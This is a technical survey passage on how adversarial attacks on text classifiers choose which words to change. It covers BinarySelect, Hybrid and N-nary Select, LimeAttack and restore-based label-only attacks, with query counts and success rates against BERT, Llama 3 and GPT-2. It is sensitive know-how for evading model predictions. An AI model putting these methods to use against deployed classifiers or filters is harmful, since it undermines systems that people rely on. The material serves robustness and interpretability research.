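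The most direct measurement comes from *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which explained the predictions of large language models such as GPT-4o on tasks including sentiment classification of film-review sentences. It used LIME and Kernel SHAP, a related method that also fits a linear model to the outputs for altered texts, with 1,000 altered texts per explanation. The paper then produced explanations from smaller, cheaper models and measured their fidelity to the expensive model. These proxy explanations reached over 90% of the fidelity of explanations made from the expensive model itself, at about 11% of the cost.

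That figure applies to proxies that passed a screening. A statistical test first checks that a proxy's explanations reach at least 90% of the original fidelity on average for the task. The method then uses the proxy only for texts on which both models give the same prediction. The result therefore does not cover an unscreened proxy, such as an attention model trained on another dataset. The screening also requires explanations from the expensive model for up to 50 texts, which can take up to 50,000 queries, so it makes sense only for someone who wants to explain many more than 50 texts.

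## Searching by halving the text: BinarySelect and Hybrid Select

Ranking words with a proxy saves queries to the target model, but the proxy may rely on different words. BinarySelect queries the target model and saves queries by deleting large pieces of the text at once. It needs about 17 queries to find one influential word in a 215-word review, while leave-one-out scores need 216. This saving depends on the assumption that deleting the half with the most influential word lowers the probability more than deleting the other half. The assumption can fail even for an additive model, where leave-one-out scores are exact.

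### How the search works

Ghosh and Rusert adapt binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by discarding half of the list at each step. Their method needs score-based access:

1. Query the target model with the whole text.
2. Split the text into two halves and query the text without each half.
3. Move into the half whose deletion lowers the probability of the predicted class more.
4. Split that half in two, delete each part from the whole text in turn, and again move into the part with the larger drop. Repeat until the part is a single word.

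The pseudocode in the paper's appendix scores each half on its own instead of scoring the text with that half removed, so it would search the wrong half. The paper's prose and diagrams both match the steps above.

One of the diagrams by Ghosh and Rusert uses the ten-word review "This movie is definitely the worst I have ever seen!" In this illustration, the probability of the predicted class is 0.9 for the whole review. It changes as follows when the search deletes one part or the other at each split:

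| Split | Without the first part | Without the second part |
|---|---|---|
| First five words / last five words | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| "worst I" / "have ever seen" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "worst" / "I" | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The search moves into the second half, then into "worst I", and returns "worst". It takes seven queries, while leave-one-out scores would take eleven.

An attack usually has to change several words, so BinarySelect stores every segment it has scored in a tree. The whole text is the root, each split adds two branches, and the single words are the leaves. To find the next word, the search goes back to the unexplored segment with the lowest stored probability. In the example, "I" and "have ever seen" tie at 0.6. Choosing "I" needs no further queries because it is a single word, whereas "have ever seen" needs at least two.

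The stored probabilities are for the text as it was when the search scored each segment, so they may be out of date once the attack has replaced "worst". The same is true of a ranking made on the intact text.

### What the search costs

Each split takes two queries, and a text of n words takes about log₂(n) splits. The first word therefore takes about

2 · log₂(n)

queries, plus one for the whole text. A 215-word review needs up to eight splits, or 17 queries. Ghosh and Rusert counted the queries on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets, with ALBERT as the target model.

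| Words found | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 17.2 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 35.9 | 57.0 |
| All, by leave-one-out scores | 39.5 | 230.6 |

On IMDB, finding ten words took a quarter of the queries that leave-one-out scoring needs. On the much shorter news items, finding ten words took nearly as many queries as scoring every word.

Ghosh and Rusert estimated a worst case of 72 queries for ten words on IMDB. Their formula assumes that each new word lies in a region half the size of the previous one. The true worst case is higher, because the third and fourth words can each lie in an untouched quarter of the text, and the next four in untouched eighths. For a 256-word text, the worst case is 110 queries, and ten words scattered at random would take just under 100. The measured count of 57 is far lower, so the ten words that BinarySelect returns must often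 be close together. The stored tree makes this more likely, because the last split also scores the chosen word's neighbour.

BinarySelect loses its advantage when an attack needs scores for most of the words. Scoring every word in an n-word text means querying all 2n − 1 segments of the tree. For a 215-word review, that is 429 queries, about twice as many as leave-one-out scoring needs.

### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

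For the same texts, Ghosh and Rusert compared the first ten words BinarySelect selected with the ten words that had the highest leave-one-out scores. They used ten random words as a baseline.

| Out of 1,000 texts per dataset | AG News, BinarySelect | AG News, random | IMDB, BinarySelect | IMDB, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts where the ten words miss the top leave-one-out word | 255 | 647 | 583 | 921 |
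| Average overlap with the leave-one-out ten | 5.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Texts with no overlap | 4 | 15 | 110 | 345 |

BinarySelect does much better than chance, but on IMDB it misses the top leave-one-out word in more than half of the reviews. When it finds that word, it usually does so early, at a median position of second.

The overlap figures probably overstate the agreement. Two random sets of ten positions in a 230-word review should share fewer than one position on average, not 1.7. The test seems to have counted repeated words such as "the" as matches wherever they occurred.

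Ghosh and Rusert point out that the test measures agreement, not which list is better for an attack. Leave-one-out scores can miss redundant words, but in some cases the problem clearly comes from the halving.

### Cancellation within a segment

Take a classifier that is additive in log odds, with a constant of zero, and a text of eight words with these weights:

4, −3, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0

The log odds of the predicted class are 3. BinarySelect makes six deletions:

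| Deleted words | Drop in log odds |
|---|---|
| Words 1 to 4 | 1 |
| Words 5 to 8 | 2 |
| Words 5 and 6 | 2 |
| Words 7 and 8 | 0 |
| Word 5 | 1 |
| Word 6 | 1 |

The search moves into the right half at the first split and returns word 5 or word 6, each with a weight of 1. It misses word 1, whose deletion alone would lower the log odds by 4 and change the label. Leave-one-out scoring finds word 1 with eight deletions. BinarySelect reaches word 1 later through the stored tree, as the second or third word it returns, after ten deletions.

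This example involves no interaction, so the drop from deleting a segment is the sum of its weights. That sum can be small even if one of the weights is large. Here the −3 cancels most of the 4. Something similar could happen in a review that puts strong praise next to a strong complaint.

Many weak words can also outweigh a strong one without any negative weights. With weights 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, the search again moves right, because 4 is more than 3. Halving is certain to find the strongest word only under strict conditions, such as when its weight exceeds the sum of the others' absolute values. The first split of a 215-word review puts over a hundred words in each half, so many small effects can add up. This may be one reason BinarySelect missed the top word more often on IMDB than on AG News.

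The first split also produces the inputs least like the training data, since half of the text is missing. A wrong choice there wastes the most queries, because the search explores the wrong half before returning to the other one.

### Redundancy within a segment

Suppose a classifier gives a review log odds of 3 if it contains "superb", "brilliant", or both. "Enjoyable" adds 0.5 and "script" adds 0.1. The review "superb acting brilliant script and an enjoyable ending" then has log odds of 3.6.

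| Deleted words | Drop in log odds |
|---|---|
| superb acting brilliant script | 3.1 |
| and an enjoyable ending | 0.5 |
| superb acting | 0 |
| brilliant script | 0.1 |
| brilliant | 0 |
| script | 0.1 |

The first split correctly leads the search to the left half. The second split puts the two strong words in different halves, so removing either half leaves one strong word to support the prediction. The search then follows the trivial effect of removing "script" and returns that word.

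Leave-one-out scores do no better on this text, giving "superb" and "brilliant" zero and ranking "enjoyable" first. BinarySelect at least records that deleting four words together lowers the log odds by 3.1, while deleting each pair separately lowers them by 0 and 0.1. The two pairs are therefore redundant, with an interaction of −3.0. BinarySelect doesn't use this, since it compares only the two parts with each other. If "superb" were in the left half and "brilliant" in the right, even the first split would not detect either word.

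### Group testing

Finding a few important items by testing many at once is an old problem. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from many US Army recruits and testing the mixture for syphilis, since a negative result would clear everyone in the pool. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, describe a procedure called binary splitting that is close to BinarySelect. If a pool tests positive, the procedure tests half of it. If that half is positive, the search continues there. If it is negative, an infected person must be in the other half, which needs no test of its own.

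Binary splitting thus takes one test per split. It finds all k infected people among n in about k · log₂(n) tests, plus a small multiple of k. BinarySelect takes two queries per split because, with text, the result for one half can't be inferred from the result for the other. A pool tests positive whenever it contains an infected sample, whatever else is in it. But deleting a segment that contains an influential word may have no effect, because another word in the segment cancels its influence or a word elsewhere supports the same prediction.

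If a model were additive in log odds, one query per split would be enough, because subtracting one part's drop from the whole segment's drop gives the other part's drop. The second query therefore adds information only when the parts interact.

Like BinarySelect, group testing loses its advantage when what it searches for is common. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that no adaptive method with guaranteed results can beat testing everyone individually once at least 36.9% of people are infected. BinarySelect loses its advantage at a lower proportion. In a 256-word text, finding about 45 randomly scattered words, or 18% of the text, takes as many queries as deleting each word once.

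For sparse problems, Aldridge and colleagues describe a refinement that first divides the items into k groups and then applies binary splitting to each group. This avoids the first tests on very large pools, which are almost sure to be positive and so give little information. For ten infected people among 215, the refinement lowers the main term from about 78 tests to 44.

### Delta debugging

Programmers use a related method, delta debugging, to shrink an input that makes a program crash. According to *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), it began with bug reports for the Mozilla browser, because many contained long web pages in which only a small part caused the failure. The method splits the input into parts, then tests each part alone and the input without each part. If a smaller version still crashes the program, the search continues with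 that version. Otherwise, it splits the input more finely. Zeller, one of the method's inventors, describes it as removing large chunks first and smaller ones later.

The result is a 1-minimal input, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. To apply the method to a classifier, a researcher replaces the condition "the program still crashes" with "the predicted class stays the same". *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021) does this for models that read computer programs, and *DD-CAM* (2026) does it for the internal features of image classifiers. For text, the procedure would be input reduction that removes words in chunks.

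Delta debugging needs only the predicted class, so it works under label-only access, where BinarySelect cannot tell the two halves apart unless deleting one of them changes the label. Delta debugging returns a set of words that is enough to keep the prediction, while BinarySelect returns words whose deletion lowers the prediction's probability. The number of tests in delta debugging can grow with the square of the input's length.

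Interactions between tokens also cause problems for delta debugging, which works best if the input is monotone, meaning that any input containing a failing part also fails. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) shows how a neural network breaks this condition. Its example is a model that predicts names for pieces of code and needs only the fragment `mItems.add()` to predict "addItem". Delta debugging stopped at a fragment with three more tokens, "size", "return" and "position", because removing any one of them changed the prediction, although removing all three together would have preserved it.

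Wang and colleagues also found that a fragment can be sufficient for a prediction without the model relying on it. The statement `log("Add item;")` alone produced "addItem", but removing it from the full program hardly changed the model's probabilities. They therefore require that an explanation produce the same prediction on its own and that removing it change the prediction. They search the smallest fragments first. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but it was fast in practice because the smallest suitable fragment never had more than three statements in over a million programs.

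### Attacks with BinarySelect

Ghosh and Rusert compared the selection methods in an attack by combining each with the same WordNet replacement step and allowing at most 15 edits per text. The table shows the results for BERT, with the number of queries averaged over all attempts.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | After, leave-one-out | After, BinarySelect | Queries, leave-one-out | Queries, BinarySelect |
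|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 97.9% | 54.4% | 70.0% | 317 | 173 |
| Yelp | 99.5% | 47.2% | 52.6% | 222 | 150 |
| AG News | 99.6% | 62.6% | 64.4% | 125 | 127 |

On Yelp, BinarySelect saved 72 queries per review, about a third, but BERT's accuracy after the attack was 5.4 points higher. On IMDB, it saved nearly half the queries, but accuracy was 15.6 points higher. It saved no queries on the short news items.

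The drawback of using fewer queries is easier to see when failed attacks are counted too. Dividing the average number of queries by the attack success rate gives the number of queries per flipped review, which BinarySelect reduced by about 25% on Yelp and 15% on IMDB.

The comparison depends heavily on the limit on edits. These results are for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDB, where its accuracy before the attack was 96.8%. The last two columns use the same division.

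| Limit on edits | Accuracy after, leave-one-out | Accuracy after, BinarySelect | Queries, leave-one-out | Queries, BinarySelect | Per flipped review, leave-one-out | Per flipped review, BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.7% | 80.8% | 266 | 78 | 828 | 472 |
| 15 | 37.2% | 58.2% | 305 | 156 | 495 | 391 |
| 30 | 20.9% | 39.5% | 337 | 231 | 430 | 390 |
| 50 | 12.0% | 27.2% | 359 | 294 | 410 | 409 |
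| None | 3.4% | 3.8% | 407 | 526 | 422 | 547 |

With a limit of five edits, BinarySelect used less than a third of the other method's queries but flipped the prediction for only half as many reviews. With no limit, both methods flipped almost every review, but BinarySelect needed 526 queries and the other method 407. Editing words in a poor order therefore requires extra queries when edits are unlimited and causes failures under a tight limit.

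The choice between the methods therefore depends on how many words an attack will have to change. Ghosh and Rusert simulated an ideal combination that receives this number in advance. It used BinarySelect for reviews that needed at most 30 edits and leave-one-out scores for the rest, and averaged 341 queries at the same final accuracy as leave-one-out scores alone. A real attacker doesn't have this number, and the target model's confidence in the original text was a poor substitute. Combinations based on confidence took 419 to 422 queries. Average confidence ranged only from 93.8% for reviews that needed the fewest edits to 97.7% for those that needed the most.

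Halving is better suited to searching characters than words, because texts contain far more characters. Ghosh and Rusert attacked a character-level classifier on sentences from film reviews, making at most five character edits. BinarySelect used 31 queries and lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 56.0%, while leave-one-out selection used 108 queries and lowered it to 47.8%.

### N-nary, Hybrid and Dynamic Select

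Belde and colleagues tried to keep BinarySelect's reduction in queries without its loss of effectiveness. Their N-nary Select splits each segment into N parts instead of two. It is equivalent to BinarySelect when N = 2 and to leave-one-out selection when N equals the number of words.

If each segment is split into N parts, finding the first word in an n-word text takes about N · log_N(n) queries, which is lowest at N = 3. For a 215-word review, the formula gives 14.7 queries for three parts, 15.5 for two, 18.0 for six and 40.6 for 24. Attacks on DistilBERT with no limit on edits took 461 queries with three parts, 569 with six and 732 with 24. Larger values of N should help when the search has to find many words, because the tree then has fewer segments between the whole text and the single words. The search may lose this advantage because the pseudocode marks only single words as explored,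 so it seems to score all N parts of a segment again when it returns to that segment.

Those repeated queries use the current, partly edited text, while other stored scores come from earlier versions. Edits lower the probability of the original class, so a segment scored after them looks more influential than an equally important one scored before them. This could keep the search in the region it has just searched.

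Hybrid Select stops splitting once a segment is short enough and then deletes its words one at a time to score them. The threshold is a share of the text's length, 10% in the main experiments. In a 200-word review, four splits produce a segment of 12 or 13 words. Scoring each word of a 13-word segment brings the total to 21 queries, not counting the one for the whole text. BinarySelect would find the first word with about 16 queries, but it would need 32 to score all thirteen because it also queries the smaller segments it creates along the way. Hybrid Select therefore needs slightly more queries to find the first word but fewer to find later ones in the same segment.

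Sentence-level Hybrid Select makes the first split at sentence boundaries. It deletes each sentence in turn, selects the one whose deletion causes the largest drop, and splits that sentence further only if it is longer than the threshold. This avoids cutting a phrase such as "not good" at the first split. It also starts with pieces smaller than halves, much as the refined form of group testing does. The pseudocode never returns to the other sentences, although success rates near 98% suggest that the program did.

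Dynamic Select chooses N based on text length. Belde and colleagues divided a separate validation set into five length ranges and recorded which N used the fewest queries in each. On IMDB, the best value was three for texts up to 600 words, two from 600 to 800, and six above 800. On AG News, it was two throughout. Hybrid Select can also use N chosen this way. The reported query counts cover the attacks but not the runs on the validation set.

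### Savings on long reviews

The table shows attacks on IMDB with no limit on edits. N-nary, Hybrid and sentence-level Hybrid Select split the text into three parts. Query counts are averages over successful attacks, and every method succeeded on at least 97% of the reviews.

| Selection method | Queries, DistilBERT | Perturbation rate, DistilBERT | Queries, Llama 3 | Perturbation rate, Llama 3 |
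|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 425 | 7% | 430 | 7% |
| BinarySelect | 484 | 9% | 547 | 10% |
| N-nary | 461 | 8% | 492 | 10% |
| Hybrid | 392 | 8% | 427 | 10% |
| Sentence-level Hybrid | 362 | 9% | 454 | 10% |
| Dynamic | 456 | 8% | 497 | 9% |
| Dynamic and Hybrid | 395 | 8% | 415 | 9% |

Belde and colleagues report that Hybrid Select uses up to 25.82% fewer queries, and give the example of a fall from 484 to 362 on DistilBERT. That example compares it with BinarySelect, which uses more queries than leave-one-out selection when edits are unlimited. Compared with leave-one-out selection, the fall is from 425 to 362, or about 15%.

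On Llama 3, the new methods barely reduced the number of queries. Hybrid Select used three fewer queries than leave-one-out selection, its combination with Dynamic Select used 15 fewer, and sentence-level Hybrid Select used 24 more. The new methods also changed 9% to 10% of the words instead of 7%, or four to six more words in a 215-word review.

The largest reduction in queries on IMDB was against GPT-2, where sentence-level Hybrid Select with six parts took an average of 428 queries and leave-one-out selection took 593. But the success rate against GPT-2 ranged from 69% to 99% across the selection methods, so these averages cover different sets of reviews. Such a wide range is also odd for attacks that are allowed to edit every word.

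Belde and colleagues also ran PWWS against DistilBERT on IMDB. It took 1,498 queries, about four times as many as Hybrid Select, but changed only 5% of the words. Much of the difference is probably because PWWS tests every substitute in advance to rank the words.

### Short texts and limits on edits

Ranking the words of a 20-word sentence by deletion takes only 21 queries, so a halving search cannot save many. The table gives the average number of queries for AG News items and for single sentences from film reviews.

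| Texts and target model | Leave-one-out | BinarySelect | Hybrid | Sentence-level Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, DeBERTa | 154 | 171 | 138 | 162 |
| AG News, Llama 3 | 155 | 184 | 152 | 175 |
| Film reviews, DeBERTa | 60 | 64 | 49 | 65 |
| Film reviews, T5 | 58 | 63 | 48 | 64 |

BinarySelect used the most queries of any method on the news items. Splitting by sentence doesn't help when the text is a single sentence, and in that case it used more queries than leave-one-out selection. Word-level Hybrid Select saved about ten queries on the film reviews.

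Against DeBERTa, Hybrid Select with two parts took 49 queries and BinarySelect took 64, but the method as described doesn't explain that saving. In a 20-word sentence, a threshold of 10% is two words. Deleting each of two words separately takes two queries, the same as another halving, so the two methods should behave alike. The programs must differ in some other way, perhaps in how often they rescore segments.

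The claim that Hybrid Select loses no effectiveness holds only when the attack may change any number of words. When Belde and colleagues limited the attack on DistilBERT to 15 edits per IMDB review, leave-one-out selection flipped the prediction for 56% of reviews with an average of 279 queries. BinarySelect flipped 37% with 141 queries, Hybrid Select with three parts flipped 39% with 124, and the sentence-level version flipped 41% with 128. Hybrid Select needs fewer queries to score the words inside a segment, but it still chooses the segment by the total effect of deleting it, so cancellation and redundancy can mislead it in the same way.

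## Fitting a linear model to labels alone: LimeAttack

BinarySelect and similar methods choose between parts of a text by comparing probabilities, which a searcher who sees only labels does not have. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses an idea from the explanation method LIME. It hides several words at a time and fits a linear model to the resulting labels.

### Why single deletions fail

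With labels alone, a word's leave-one-out score is 1 if deleting the word changes the label and 0 otherwise. If a model is additive in log odds, deleting a word changes the label only when the word's weight exceeds the margin, which is the log odds in favour of the predicted class. In a review with a margin of 4 whose strongest words weigh 2, 1.5 and 1, every word scores 0.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran into this problem in an experiment on product reviews in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words per prediction, so they knew which words mattered. A greedy procedure that removed one word at a time did poorly on the trees, because changing one word often had no effect on the prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered for both types of model.

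### How LIME works

LIME explains one prediction with a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to the target model's outputs for many altered versions of the text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Draw a random number between one and the number of distinct words in the text, then choose that many words at random and delete them. Record a mask with 1 for each remaining word and 0 for each deleted word.
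2. Query the target model with the shortened text.
3. Give the result a weight that falls as more words are missing.
4. Repeat these steps, 5,000 times by default.
5. Fit a linear function of the mask, g(z) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θ_d z_d, by minimising the sum of weight × (output − g(z))².

The coefficient θ of a word is its influence. The output in step 5 is normally a probability, but Ribeiro and colleagues also allow a binary indicator that is 1 if the model predicts the class and 0 otherwise, so LIME also works with labels alone.

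The weight of a masked text is

weight = exp( −(1 − √(share of words kept))² / (2ν²) )

where ν is the width, 0.25 by default. A text with a quarter of its words missing gets a weight of 0.87, one with half missing 0.50, and an empty text 0.0003. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and the choice can matter. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

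Suppose a classifier starts from log odds of −2 for "positive" and adds 3 for "brilliant", 1.5 for "moving", 1 for "funny" and nothing for "and". The review is "brilliant, moving and funny", and the random draws include the whole text once and each mask that hides one or two words once. The searcher doesn't see the log odds.

| Mask | Words left | Log odds | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
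| 1 1 1 1 | brilliant, moving, and, funny | 3.5 | positive | 1.00 |
| 0 1 1 1 | moving, and, funny | 0.5 | positive | 0.87 |
| 1 0 1 1 | brilliant, and, funny | 2.0 | positive | 0.87 |
| 1 1 0 1 | brilliant, moving, funny | 3.5 | positive | 0.87 |
| 1 1 1 0 | brilliant, moving, and | 2.5 | positive | 0.87 |
| 0 0 1 1 | and, funny | −1.0 | negative | 0.50 |
| 0 1 0 1 | moving, funny | 0.5 | positive | 0.50 |
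| 0 1 1 0 | moving, and | −0.5 | negative | 0.50 |
| 1 0 0 1 | brilliant, funny | 2.0 | positive | 0.50 |
| 1 0 1 0 | brilliant, and | 1.0 | positive | 0.50 |
| 1 1 0 0 | brilliant, moving | 2.5 | positive | 0.50 |

No single deletion changes the label, so all four leave-one-out scores are zero. Fitting the linear function to the labels, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, gives 0.48 for "brilliant", 0.21 for "moving", 0.21 for "funny" and −0.06 for "and". The fit ranks the strongest word first but doesn't show the difference between "moving" and "funny", because hiding either one has the same effect on the labels.

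The score of "and" should be zero, but it is slightly off because a linear function cannot reproduce these labels. Although the classifier is additive in log odds, converting log odds to labels creates interactions between words. For example, once "brilliant" is removed, the label stays positive only if "moving" and "funny" are both present.

### LimeAttack's ranking

LimeAttack uses as many masked texts as the input has words, so a film-review sentence of average length (18 words) takes 18 queries instead of LIME's 5,000. It replaces the hidden words with the mask token, fits a linear model to the labels, leaves out stop words and sorts the remaining words by coefficient.

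Eighteen labels are too few to determine a full ranking of 18 words. For a given set of masks, the labels can form at most 262,144 patterns, while the words have about 6 × 10¹⁵ possible orders. The linear model also has one more coefficient than there are masked texts, which means many different sets of coefficients can match the labels exactly. The paper's formula penalises the number of non-zero coefficients, which favours solutions with few influential words.

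The attack doesn't need the full ranking, though. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words, which allows one change in an 18-word sentence. The ranking is useful if a suitable word is near the top.

Explanations from much larger samples are more reliable. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of masked texts grows. Their guarantee requires the number of masked texts to grow with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, but this is a worst-case bound. On reviews of about 30 distinct words, 5,000 masked texts were enough for a close match with their predictions. Stability remains a concern for LIME in general, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of its variants, lists it among the gaps in earlier research.

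LimeAttack's weight formula also differs from LIME's. It uses the similarity between a masked text and the original instead of the distance. It also uses a width of 25 but omits the factor of 100 by which LIME's program multiplies the distance. Taken literally, the formula gives every masked version of an 18-word text a weight above 0.97, so the weighting would hardly matter.

### Searching for substitutes without probabilities

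After ranking the words, LimeAttack goes through them in order and tries replacing each with up to 50 of its neighbours in a word embedding space. It queries the target model with each new text and, if any of them changes the label, returns the one most similar to the original.

If none of the candidate texts changes the label, the attack has to choose which ones to develop further. TextFooler would keep the substitute that lowers the probability of the original label most, but LimeAttack has only the labels, which are all the same. It uses a beam search, filling a third of the beam with the texts most similar to the original, a third with the least similar and a third with random ones. The least similar texts are more likely to change the label but also more likely to change the meaning.

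Zhu and colleagues compared this mixture with simpler rules on film-review sentences, attacking BERT with a limit of 1,000 queries.

| Texts kept in the beam | Attack success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 35.8% | 165 |
| Least similar | 31.5% | 87 |
| Random | 32.1% | 107 |
| Mixture | 39.3% | 153 |

The choice of texts can matter only when the attack is allowed to change at least two words, which under the 10% limit requires a text of more than 20 words.

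### Results with 100 queries

In the main experiments, each attack was limited to 100 queries per text. On an average film-review sentence, the ranking uses 18 queries, and the other 82 are enough to try all the substitutes for one word and some for the next. LimeAttack cannot query one masked text per word on the Yahoo dataset of questions and answers, because texts there average 151 words and the ranking alone would exceed the limit.

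The table compares LimeAttack with the best of four other label-only attacks on each dataset. The target model was BERT.

| Dataset | LimeAttack | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 29.2% | 27.0% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 27.8% | 26.1% |
| AG's News | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| Yahoo | 37.4% | 36.3% |
| SNLI | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 56.3% | 56.0% |

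LimeAttack was ahead in every test, but by only 0.3 to 2.2 points. Each rate comes from 1,000 texts, so a different sample of texts could easily shift it by a point or more. Zhu and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which measures the variation due to randomness in the attack but not the variation due to the choice of texts. PivotAttack, which searches for sets of words, later beat LimeAttack by 7.4 points on MR in its own comparison.

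Zhu and colleagues also asked people to label 200 altered film-review sentences. The labelers were 76.7% accurate, compared with 81.2% on the originals, so most of the altered sentences kept their sentiment.

### Tests of the ranking

To test the ranking, Zhu and colleagues chose the words at random and left the rest of the attack unchanged. The success rate against BERT fell from 39.3% to 30.1% on MR and from 36.5% to 32.1% on SST-2. Random order also took slightly more queries (157 versus 153 on MR), although it used none for ranking.

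This is good evidence that the ranking contains useful information, but the test allowed 1,000 queries. With only 100, the ranking uses a much larger share of them, and the paper has no random-order results for that setting.

A label-based ranking should be worse than one made from probabilities, but Zhu and colleagues do not compare the two within the same attack. They come closest in two other experiments:

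- In an attack with access to probabilities, they replaced the deletion ranking with LIME scores. The attacks were about equally successful on MR, but deletion needed fewer edits (a perturbation rate of 16.3% against 17.4% for BERT). LIME had no advantage when single deletions already gave useful scores.
- They compared LimeAttack with TextFooler, which sees probabilities, and set no limit on queries. Against BERT on MR, LimeAttack succeeded on 47.6% of sentences with 821 queries, and TextFooler on 46.5% with 51. LimeAttack's wider search could make up for a worse ranking, so the similar success rates don't show that the rankings are equally good.

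### Attacks that restore words

Most other label-only attacks start with a heavily altered text past the decision boundary, where the label has already changed, and move back towards the original. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) introduced this approach. Every label-only attack in *LBA*'s 2026 comparison starts this way.

*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores original words one at a time, each time choosing the word that brings the text closest to the original without undoing the label change, and stops when no more can be restored this way. Finally, it looks for better synonyms for the words that still differ. The table shows the share of words changed in attacks on a convolutional network, with a limit of 1,000 queries.

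| Dataset | After the random start | With restoring, without the final stage | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 39.2% | 11.7% | 11.2% |
| AG's News | 43.5% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| IMDB | 31.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from restoring words. The attack lowered the network's accuracy to 1.4% or less on these datasets, but its success rate can't be compared with LimeAttack's because the changes to MR sentences exceed LimeAttack's 10% limit on average.

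*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) uses a simpler restoring step. It tests each changed word separately to see whether restoring it keeps the new label. It ranks the words that pass by how similar the text is to the original after each is restored, then restores them in that order until the original label returns. Unlike HQA-Attack, it doesn't update the ranking after each restoration.

After HQA-Attack's restoring step, every remaining change is necessary, because undoing any one of them brings the original label back. So if either of two words, such as "superb" and "brilliant", is enough to keep the original label, both stay in the set of changed words.

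The words that remain changed at the end may not be the most influential ones. Suppose a review has a log-odds margin of 3, and replacing three of its words lowers the log odds by 3.5, 2 and 1.5. Changing the strongest word alone would flip the label, and so would changing the other two together. If restoring the strongest word improves the similarity most, HQA-Attack restores it first and ends with the two weaker words changed. The result also depends on the random start and on the synonyms used.

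Near the decision boundary, even a single change often affects the label, and two other attacks use this to score words or choose substitutes. Yu, Wang and colleagues, in *TextHacker*, learn which words matter from label changes when they substitute words in a text that has already crossed the boundary. Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, gets close to the boundary by removing whole sentences:

1. Classify each sentence of the review separately and collect those with the opposite label.
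2. Add sentences with the original label until the collection as a whole gets that label.
3. Test substitutes in this shorter text, or in a single sentence, when they don't change the label of the whole review.

Saxena assumes that the effects of sentences add up. The number of combinations to test in step 2 can grow exponentially with the number of sentences.

### Words that matter only together

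LimeAttack assumes that the contributions of words are additive. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the text being explained. Leemann and colleagues prove that transformers cannot represent additive models.

Mardaoui and Garreau derive LIME's coefficients for a label that depends on a combination of words, where the model outputs 1 only if all p words are present. When the text is long and the width is so large that all masked texts count equally, each of the p words gets a coefficient of about 6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2)). That is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for each of two words and 0.3 for each of three.

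LIME's coefficients for a sum of models are the sums of its coefficients for each model, so the same formula covers other ways two words can combine. For a label that is positive if at least one of the two words is present, the output is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, and each coefficient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The last column gives the corresponding values at LIME's default width.

| The label is positive if the text contains | Leave-one-out score from labels, each word | LIME coefficient, very large width | LIME coefficient, default width |
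|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| At least one of them | 0 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Both or neither | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

In the first two cases, LIME correctly gives both words high scores. But with a large width it gives the same scores whether an attacker has to replace one word or both. It also gives 0.5 to each word if the output is the average of z₁ and z₂, with no interaction.

The third case could arise from "not bad" in an otherwise positive review. Removing either word changes the label, so single deletions find both. LIME with a large kernel width gives both words a coefficient of zero, because each word supports the label when the other is present and counts equally against it when the other is absent. The default width reduces the problem by giving more weight to texts with few missing words. LimeAttack would not benefit from this if its code follows the printed formula,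 which gives all the texts nearly equal weight.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest checking an explanation by measuring how well the linear model predicts the outputs for the masked texts. This wouldn't reveal the problem in LimeAttack, because its linear model has enough coefficients to match nearly any set of labels. Testing fidelity would require more masked texts and therefore more queries.

A decision tree can represent combinations of words, so Zhu and colleagues tried one in place of the linear model. With 100 queries per text, the success rate against BERT on SST-2 was 27.9% with the tree and 27.8% with LIME. With 2,000 queries, the tree reached 44.1% and LIME 42.5%. But Kernel SHAP, whose scores are also additive, reached 44.3%, so the tree's advantage over LIME probably didn't come from representing combinations of words.

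## Why transformers do not fit additive explanations: the SLALOM study

LimeAttack, LIME and most of the other methods described so far give each word one number and assume that the numbers can be added together. Most of the classifiers they explain are transformers, and in a 2025 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Leemann and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer cannot compute such a sum except in trivial cases. They propose a surrogate model, SLALOM, which gives each token two numbers and combines them with a softmax, as attention does.

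### Why repeating a token changes nothing

In an attention layer, every token supplies a value vector, which is a list of numbers computed from the token. The layer combines the vectors of all n tokens:

attention output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

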